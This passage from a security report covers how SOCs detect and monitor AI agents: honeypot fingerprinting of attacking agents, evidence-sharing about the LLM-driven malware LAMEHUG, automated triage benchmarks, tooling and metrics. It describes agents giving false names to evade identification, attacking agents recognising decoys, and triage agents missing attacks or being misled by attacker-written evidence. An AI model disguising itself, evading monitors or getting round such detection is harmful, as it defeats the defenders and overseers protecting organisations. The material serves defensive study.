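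Many agents gave a false name at first, often that of a retired model. The first name given was correct in 76 per cent of runs. Ignoring placeholders and commonly borrowed names raised this to 89 per cent. If an agent gave no believable name, the system compared sequences of two to five characters in its writing with those in samples from known models. To identify the harness, the decoys tested behaviour such as how long it waited before abandoning a stalled request.

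| Study | What it identified | Candidates | Correct | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Model | 15 | 90% | 7% |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Harness | 4 | 92% | 25% |
| *Trace*, cited by Pasquini and colleagues | Model family, from commands typed on a decoy | 7 | 98% | 14% |

These figures can't be compared with a SOC detector's false-alarm rate. Every visitor in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments was an agent, so the results don't measure how often the system would mistake a person or a script for an agent. *Trace* used a single attack scenario and only one model from each family, which probably made the task easier.

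Other researchers have looked for signs of agents in network traffic and in code published on GitHub. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite both kinds of study as early evidence that agents leave recognisable traces, but give no error rates.

### How long the signs last

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect such signs to be short-lived. They wrote in May 2026 that nobody had shown that model fingerprinting could work inside a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues have since shown that it can under test conditions, and their results suggest that some signs can survive a simple disguise. When they told six models to give a false name, the names no longer helped to identify the agents, but the agents' writing still did.

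Such a fingerprint probably lasts about as long as the software version behind it. A new model may write differently, and an update to a harness may change how long it waits. The defender then has to collect new samples, though Pasquini and colleagues' system can add a model from a few recorded runs without retraining. This maintenance is manageable and takes much less work than tracking malware that changes every hour.

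Attackers can also learn to recognise the decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots 97 per cent of the time when its prompt included clues, and 19 per cent of the time without them. A widely available decoy is therefore likely to stop working once those clues circulate. People don't necessarily recognise decoys any better. In a study that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers who explored a network interacted with its decoys, even when they had been warned about them.

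Signs of an attack will probably remain useful for detection longer than signs that an AI agent is carrying it out. The security company Sophos (2026) argues from its own investigations that AI has changed the speed of intrusions more than their fundamentals. Attackers still have to get in, move between machines and take data out through channels that defenders can observe. Sophos has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells monitoring of those channels, but the argument fits the case of GTG-1002, which used mostly familiar tools.

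### Sharing evidence without a file hash

Organisations can share several things about an attack even if it leaves no file worth hashing. LAMEHUG provides an example of each.

| Evidence | In LAMEHUG's case | Who could search for it | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | The server that received the stolen data | Any organisation with network logs | The attackers change servers |
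| Account identifiers | The access tokens, probably stolen, that it used to reach the model | The company that runs the model service | The tokens' owner cancels them |
| Prompts | The request for commands that copy documents | The model service, or anyone with a copy of the malware | The attackers reword it |
| Sequence of actions | Collect system details, copy documents to one folder, send them out | Any organisation with detailed records from its computers | The attackers steal something else or work differently |

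Google published two of LAMEHUG's prompts in full. Another model provider could search for them, or for close variations, without needing the malware.

A SOC could share the sequence as a rule like this invented one:

```
same computer, within 15 minutes:
  1. a program contacts a language-model service
  2. the program starts a command shell
  3. documents from several folders appear in one new folder
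  4. the computer uploads the folder to an unfamiliar address
```

The rule doesn't depend on the wording of the commands, so it could catch LAMEHUG even if the model phrased them differently each time. It might also flag an approved assistant that backs up a user's files, so each organisation that receives the rule should test it on old logs first.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues prioritise methods and tool use over addresses and hashes because they are harder for an attacker to change. This is sensible for detecting the next attack, but less so for connecting two existing ones. Suppose a fifth of unrelated attacks use the same model and harness. Finding that combination at two victims then multiplies the odds of a common attacker by at most five. If only one unrelated attack in 10,000 would use the same server, a server match could multiply the odds by up to 10,000. In the July 2026 intrusion,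 too, credentials and a server name linked the two companies' investigations.

Shared evidence can also be false. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a case in which attackers fed the domains of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other security teams then blocked those companies. An exchange should therefore pass on the evidence behind each warning and let recipients withdraw a block quickly.

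### Privacy and commercial obstacles

Prompts are among the most useful and most sensitive things a provider could share. An attacker's conversation with a model may contain passwords and personal records stolen from a victim, and a conversation that looks suspicious may belong to an innocent customer and contain confidential work. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep only the personal data they need, which conflicts with storing detailed records in case they help a later investigation.

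A provider could share the repeated instruction without the surrounding conversation. Account identifiers are easier to protect, because organisations can replace each one with a code and compare the codes. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe methods that would let a central body see that the same agent appears in several incident reports without learning who filed them. Few organisations use such methods, and they add work.

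Commercial interests also discourage sharing. A record of which agents delegate work to each other may reveal how a company operates or who its partners are. A detailed account of misuse may embarrass the provider whose model the attackers used and help other attackers copy their methods. Companies have sometimes resisted formal schemes for sharing threat information, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues concede that the industry might ignore their proposed standard.

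Joining an exchange takes time and expertise that small organisations may lack, and the data they receive is often bulky and poorly explained. A public alert with a tested rule would probably help them more than access to millions of raw signals. But attackers can read public alerts too, so a provider may first warn the organisations under attack privately, while everyone else waits.

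## Staff, tools and costs

A SOC that monitors AI agents needs people who can test detectors, read traces, explain what each agent is for and stop an agent safely. Most organisations will give this work to existing staff, including the agent's owner, who usually works outside the SOC.

### Who does the new work

Detection engineers write and maintain a SOC's rules, and with agents they also have to test models. After each model update, an engineer reruns the saved tasks and attacks and decides whether the agent needs a new baseline. If a company has 40 agents that each change once a month, and each retest takes half a day, retesting will occupy one engineer full time.

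Analysts have to follow a trace from the instruction to the outcome, which requires some knowledge of prompts, tools, delegation and the business. An analyst who has never worked with accounts may not know that the invoice agent opens contracts only when a price is in dispute.

The agent's owner can fill that gap. For the invoice agent, this might be the head of accounts, who knows that invoices surge at the end of a quarter, whether Northfield is a supplier, and what a half-day pause would cost. The owner needs a deputy for nights and holidays. But the owner shouldn't be able to close an alert alone, because they want the agent to keep working and may be the one misusing it.

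Responders need to know how to stop each agent, along with its sub-agents and scripts. They should practise on a test copy, since the first attempt often reveals a missing permission or an unknown scheduled job.

### What happens to junior analysts

Many SOCs have three tiers of analysts. Tier 1, usually the most junior, decides whether to close or escalate each alert. Tier 2 investigates the escalated alerts, and tier 3 handles the hardest cases and searches for intruders no detector has flagged. Agent alerts fit this system poorly because even the first decision may require reading a trace. A SOC can send these alerts straight to tier 2 or use software to prepare a summary for tier 1.

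AI is taking over some of tier 1's ordinary work. Four surveys from 2026 asked security staff about this, and vendors paid for all of them.

| Survey | Sample | Who paid | One finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS | 444 practitioners and 69 executives | Dataminr, as sponsor | 79% use AI or machine learning, but 36% have made it part of a defined workflow |
| Swimlane | 500 security workers in the US and UK | Swimlane, which sells security automation | 24% say AI limits their skills |
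| Strike48 | 534 security and IT leaders in the US, UK and Canada | Strike48, which sells AI agents to SOCs | 42% are retraining tier 1 analysts to supervise agents |
| Prophet Security | 250 IT and security professionals | Prophet Security, which sells automated triage | Organisations leave 28% of alerts uninvestigated |

The SANS figures come from Crowley's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), and Dataminr's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) confirms the sponsorship. The largest group of respondents, 81 people, worked in the cybersecurity industry (SANS, 2026), so the sample's security operations may be more advanced than a typical company's.

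Surveys give different figures for AI use in SOCs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 74 per cent of Strike48's respondents have deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36 per cent in May. In Prophet Security's survey, 40 per cent use AI in daily work. The two surveys had different questions and respondents. TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI’s impact, but worries remain* reports that 74 per cent of leaders in the Swimlane survey called their use of AI extensive, compared with 49 per cent of practitioners. A survey of leaders alone, like Strike48's, may therefore overstate AI use.

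In the Swimlane survey, 62 per cent said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24 per cent said it was limiting them. Of the 24 per cent, 91 per cent still reported higher job satisfaction, so a manager can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem. However, Swimlane didn't test anyone's skills. Almost half of its respondents expected SOC analyst jobs to become harder to get, while 30 per cent of the leaders Strike48 surveyed said they were adding entry-level analysts.

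Crowley mainly worries that analysts will accept confident, well-written AI output that they lack the expertise to challenge. SANS sells training, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the problem is real for a junior analyst who has only ever approved a machine's verdicts. One remedy is to have juniors assess a sample of alerts each week without seeing the AI's answer, which gives them practice and gives the SOC an independent check on the software.

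### How automated triage works

Automated triage is attractive because investigations take so long. According to IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026), respondents to Prophet Security's survey put the average investigation at 75 minutes, compared with the 30 minutes assumed in this report's earlier examples. Three quarters of their organisations receive more than 50 alerts a day. Investigating 50 alerts at that pace would take about 62 hours, or nearly eight full shifts.

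For the Northfield alert, an automated system would work through four steps.

1. It collects context, such as the agent's task, its owner and the list of suppliers it may email.
2. It queries the logs. It might ask whether anyone else has written to Northfield, then look up what the agent read before it opened the contract.
3. It proposes a verdict and lists the evidence.
4. It closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

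An ordinary SOAR playbook can do the first step and run a fixed set of searches. A language model can choose each search based on the last result, which helps in cases nobody foresaw. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system in which one agent chooses how to investigate, others fetch evidence from the SIEM and similar systems, and another weighs the evidence and writes the decision. Leehealey, an executive at Strike48, wants agents to gather the context and analysts to make the decision.

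### Why triage agents miss attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find the evidence they need. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity through a SIEM and selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. They gave GPT-4.1, an older model, one alert at a time, and it had to decide what to search for.

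The researchers tried five common designs. The best ran up to three searches before deciding and missed 40 per cent of the attack alerts. The worst checked its own answer with a series of questions, used more than six times as much text, and missed 70 per cent.

Many of the errors followed searches that found nothing. One design closed 99 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but only 30 per cent when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking a model to review its own work added errors. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

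Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among agents with different roles. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict. A second agent sees the evidence, but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. A third decides between them or asks for more evidence. The system can close an alert only if it has found positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough.

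In one case, an employee's account logged in to the mail server seven times in three minutes, and the first agent classified this as an attack. The second found no failed logins or outside addresses in the log and noted that mail programs often reconnect. The third correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It took about 13 seconds and cost 11 US cents per alert. One of its three agents may be enough to achieve much of this improvement. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50 of the 54 attacks, as many as the full system, while using less than a fifth of the text. Adding the other two agents reduced false alarms from five to one, but the overall difference between the two setups was not statistically significant.

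The attack alerts were also fairly similar. All but five came from two kinds of automated website scanning, and AIDA missed four of the other five. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, it missed one of 20. In that case, it searched for a web address that appeared only once in a scan of many addresses, found only the original alert, and closed the alert. None of the alerts concerned a company's own AI agents, so this test doesn't show how well AIDA would handle the Northfield email.

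### How the results compare

Other tests use newer models or different kinds of evidence. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an investigation agent built by their employer, Amazon Web Services, on 794 simulated cloud incidents and false alarms. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on alerts from recorded network traffic. Tsegai and colleagues say that benchmark supplies the relevant recording with each alert, so the model doesn't have to find it.

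| System | Attacks missed | False alarms escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Best common design, tested by Tsegai and colleagues | 91 of 225 (40%) | 1 of 1,022 (0.1%) |
| AIDA, on the same alerts | 7 of 225 (3%) | 12 of 1,022 (1%) |
| Amazon's agent, tested by Begimher and colleagues | 14 of 475 (3%) | 85 of 319 (27%) |
| GPT-5, in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the same test | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |

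AIDA isn't necessarily better than Amazon's agent at dismissing false alarms. Begimher and colleagues designed their harmless cases to look suspicious, while most of AIDA's harmless alerts were ordinary mail logins and routine network events. Amazon's agent dismissed only 48 per cent of false alarms about malicious files, which the researchers attribute to limited records from inside the machines.

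Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts catch 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. But these estimates come from SOC operations, not from the same 794 cases, so they aren't proof that the agent outperforms analysts. The agent also reported only 42 per cent of the further findings that engineers expected from a thorough investigation of the attacks, so an analyst would still have to establish how far an intruder had got.

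Choosing a model by its reputation or size is risky. With AIDA, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's score on the 300 alerts, while Llama 3.1 8B detected only 5 of the 54 attacks. A model that can judge evidence may still be bad at finding it. Llama was the best detector in Henshaw and Karmakar's experiment, but there the researchers had already condensed the logs into short descriptions.

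Vendors' figures are harder to interpret. In a contributed article in The Hacker News, Prophet Security claims accuracy "consistently above 98%" but describes no test. If only one alert in 1,000 is real, software that closes every alert is 99.9 per cent accurate but misses every real one. Buyers should ask how many attacks the software missed.

### What triage saves and costs

In the earlier example, a company received 10,000 alerts a day, about ten of them real, and its ten analysts could check 120 a day. If AIDA's error rates held there, it would escalate about 127 alerts a day, including nearly all the real ones, at a daily cost of about 1,100 dollars. At Amazon's false-alarm rate, more than 2,600 alerts would remain for the analysts. The company therefore needs to test a product on its own alerts before it can estimate the savings.

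Companies that already use AI report smaller gains. In Prophet Security's survey, 72 per cent of them estimated that it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, and 18 per cent by more than half.

A SOC can also reduce the cost and delay of each verdict. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, used a cloud model to route each alert to a specialised model, which ran on the company's own machines and wrote three to five short reasons. They report 94 per cent accuracy in grading risk and 41 per cent less delay than with full written reasoning. Keeping the detailed analysis in-house also avoids sending sensitive logs to a supplier. Hugging Face's investigators did this by running their own model.

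### Monitoring the SOC's own AI

Triage agents can read much of an organisation's security data, and some can close alerts or disable accounts. Like any language model used as a detector, they also read text written by attackers, such as a web request that claims to be part of an approved test. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately misleading evidence could cause wrong decisions, but they didn't test this.

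The SOC should give its triage agent an identity and a full trace, like any other agent. Read-only access is enough for investigation, and a separate program can carry out any response after checking it against a fixed list. In AIDA, a program without a language model runs every search and records the result in a log that agents can add to but not overwrite. The triage agent also shouldn't be able to close alerts about itself.

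Missed attacks are hard to spot because a wrongly closed alert looks the same as a correctly closed one. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would wrongly close about one real alert every three days, among nearly 10,000 correct closures a day. An analyst who reviewed 100 closed alerts a day would expect to find about one of these errors a year. Planting test attacks is far more efficient. If the SOC plants 20 a week and the agent misses six after a model update, the SOC will know within days that something has gone wrong.

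Security teams also need to monitor how often the agent's searches return nothing. If the share of empty results suddenly rises, a log source may have stopped working, and the agent may be closing alerts because the evidence never arrived.

Most organisations are cautious about autonomy. In Strike48's survey, 30 per cent of teams let their agents act with high or full autonomy, while 47 per cent have people carry out or approve actions. Of the respondents, 57 per cent said proven accuracy in their own environment would make them trust an agent. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, told PCQuest, a technology magazine, that reviewing an autonomous system's past decisions is especially important in the first 90 to 180 days. He said Sophos closes more than half of its cases autonomously. That figure doesn't show how many of the closures were correct.

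### Three ways to buy agent monitoring

A company can extend its SIEM and UEBA, buy a separate product that monitors agents, or use the controls built into the platform its agents run on.

| | Extended SIEM and UEBA | Separate monitoring product | Platform controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Exabeam, Securonix, Splunk | TrueFoundry's gateway | Microsoft, Google, OpenAI |
| What it can see | Activity across the company, plus any traces that agents send | Model and tool calls that pass through it | Prompts, tool calls and blocked requests on that platform |
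| Where it fails | Without good traces, one agent looks like several accounts | Agents can bypass it, and it can't see what a tool does afterwards | It doesn't cover other platforms, and may not export everything |
| Main costs | Log storage, rules and investigation | A licence, connecting every agent and keeping another system running | Subscriptions, integration and dependence on one supplier |

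Extending the SIEM lets analysts see agent activity alongside the logins, emails and file access they already investigate. Hunt, of Securonix, argues for this approach and warns against treating agents as a separate discipline. Splunk makes a similar claim about its own analytics.

SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam expands Agent Behavior Analytics to secure AI agents* (2026) reports that in April Exabeam announced monitoring for ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. The company claimed that its new features together covered all the ways to attack agents. In a later paper, however, Exabeam says that Copilot's built-in activity is only partly observable because Microsoft doesn't provide a comprehensive feed. Exabeam is also still developing software to record custom agents and researching how to link one agent's several credentials. Until then, it recommends giving an agent a single user account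 where possible, so that existing UEBA rules apply to it.

A separate product is most useful as a gateway between agents and their tools, because it can block calls as well as record them. But it can't do either for calls that bypass it, such as those an agent makes through a direct connection to the mail server. If the gateway fails, the company must either stop its agents or let them run unchecked.

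Platform controls can access the most detail, but the customer may not receive it. According to Exabeam, OpenAI's compliance feed for ChatGPT includes the user's email address, conversations and tool calls, while the feed for Gemini doesn't consistently identify the user. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, still in preview when Exabeam wrote, should make agents easier to identify. A company that uses all three platforms would still need somewhere to combine the records.

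Neither Exabeam's paper nor Hunt's article gives a price, but a buyer can estimate some of the costs. The earlier 40-step run produced 1.64 million tokens of logs if the SOC stored every model call in full. At four bytes a token, 10,000 such runs a day would fill about 66 gigabytes. If storage in the SIEM cost £2 a gigabyte, an invented price, the bill would be about £48,000 a year. Storing each message once would reduce it to about £2,300. In a survey sponsored by Elastic (2025), SANS (2025) found that 42 per cent of SOCs put all incoming data into a SIEM, often with no plan for retrieving or managing it.

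For most companies, it makes sense to use the platform's controls to block dangerous actions and the SIEM to investigate across systems. A separate gateway becomes worthwhile when a company runs agents on several platforms or builds its own agents.

### How much has to change

Bugal says existing SOC architectures may not need a complete redesign, and fitting AI into established workflows is more urgent. Thyaga Vasudevan, an executive at the cloud security company Skyhigh Security, wants a bigger change. In SecurityInfoWatch's *The SOC Is Entering the Age of Agentic AI*, he argues that a hijacked agent can look routine and finish its work before a SOC reacts. He wants software to check each action against context, policy and intent before it runs. He still considers detection important, but not as the first line of defence any more.

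Each man recommends an approach that suits his employer. Bugal mainly discusses AI that helps a SOC investigate, while Vasudevan discusses business agents that a SOC must watch. They agree on quite a lot where their subjects overlap. Like Vasudevan, Bugal wants companies to control which applications may connect to their accounts, and to let people interrupt actions that could cause serious harm.

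The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors combine the two approaches in their official guidance, which recommends both logging agents' tool use and requiring human approval for some actions. Strike48 found that 87 per cent of leaders are redesigning their SOCs because of agents, but this doesn't settle the dispute, since a leader who is only retraining staff might call that a redesign.

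A company can probably keep its SIEM, its escalation process and most of its rules. The main technical changes are to the agents. Developers have to make them export good traces and add a point where software can hold a risky action. The SOC can't add these later by buying a better detector.

### An order of adoption

A small team, with perhaps three people and a dozen agents, should begin with measures that need little analysis.

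1. List the agents, give each one an owner and its own account, and remove permissions it doesn't need.
2. Require approval for a few actions that are hard to undo, such as paying a new supplier or deleting logs.
3. Turn on the platform's logs and send the list of actions to the existing SIEM or to an outside monitoring service.
4. Write a handful of behaviour rules, for example for a confidential attachment sent to a new recipient.
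5. Practise stopping each important agent, including outside office hours.
6. Try automated triage, with a person checking every closure at first.

A team this size should leave custom baselines until later, because it will struggle to maintain them. An outside service can cover nights, but the contract should state whether the service's staff may stop an agent without calling the owner.

A large team needs the same foundations, but should turn them into standards before hundreds of agents exist.

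1. Refuse to deploy an agent without a registered owner, a separate identity and a trace in the company's chosen format.
2. Put a gateway or platform control in front of high-risk tools.
3. Test detectors on old logs and planted attacks, and repeat the tests after each change to a model or tool.
4. Add baselines, beginning with agents that do narrow, repetitive jobs.
5. Run automated triage beside analysts for three to six months, then let it close the types of alert on which it has proved reliable.
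6. Automate containment, beginning with brief holds on single actions.

Both teams should collect logs quickly. Bugal suggests near-real-time collection for critical systems rather than a 15-minute wait.

### Measuring progress

Crowley reports that 70 per cent of respondents count the incidents they handle. This is the most common SOC measure, but it shows only how busy a SOC is, not whether it is improving. Other measures are more useful for monitoring AI agents.

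| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents logged | Agents with usable traces ÷ all agents found running | The registry may omit unknown agents |
| Precision | Real incidents ÷ alerts investigated | Stricter thresholds can raise it while missing more attacks |
| Detection rate | Planted attacks caught ÷ planted attacks | Real attackers may use other methods |
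| Time to detect | From the first harmful action to the moment a person is notified | It omits incidents that nobody found |
| Time to stop | From the decision to stop to the agent's last action | Sub-agents and scripts may continue after the agent itself stops |

Suppose a company has 40 registered agents, 38 of which send traces, and a search of network traffic finds 60 agents running. The company is logging 63 per cent of its agents, although the figure for registered agents alone is 95 per cent. If an analyst pauses an agent at 14:00 and its sub-agent sends a last email at 14:09, the time to stop is nine minutes, even if the main agent stopped at once.

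Small teams will have few real incidents to measure. If 2 of 20 alerts are real incidents, precision is 10 per cent, but the long-run precision could plausibly be from 1 to 32 per cent. These teams will learn more from monthly drills in which someone makes a test agent misbehave without warning the analyst on duty, then records when the analyst notices and when the agent's last action stops.
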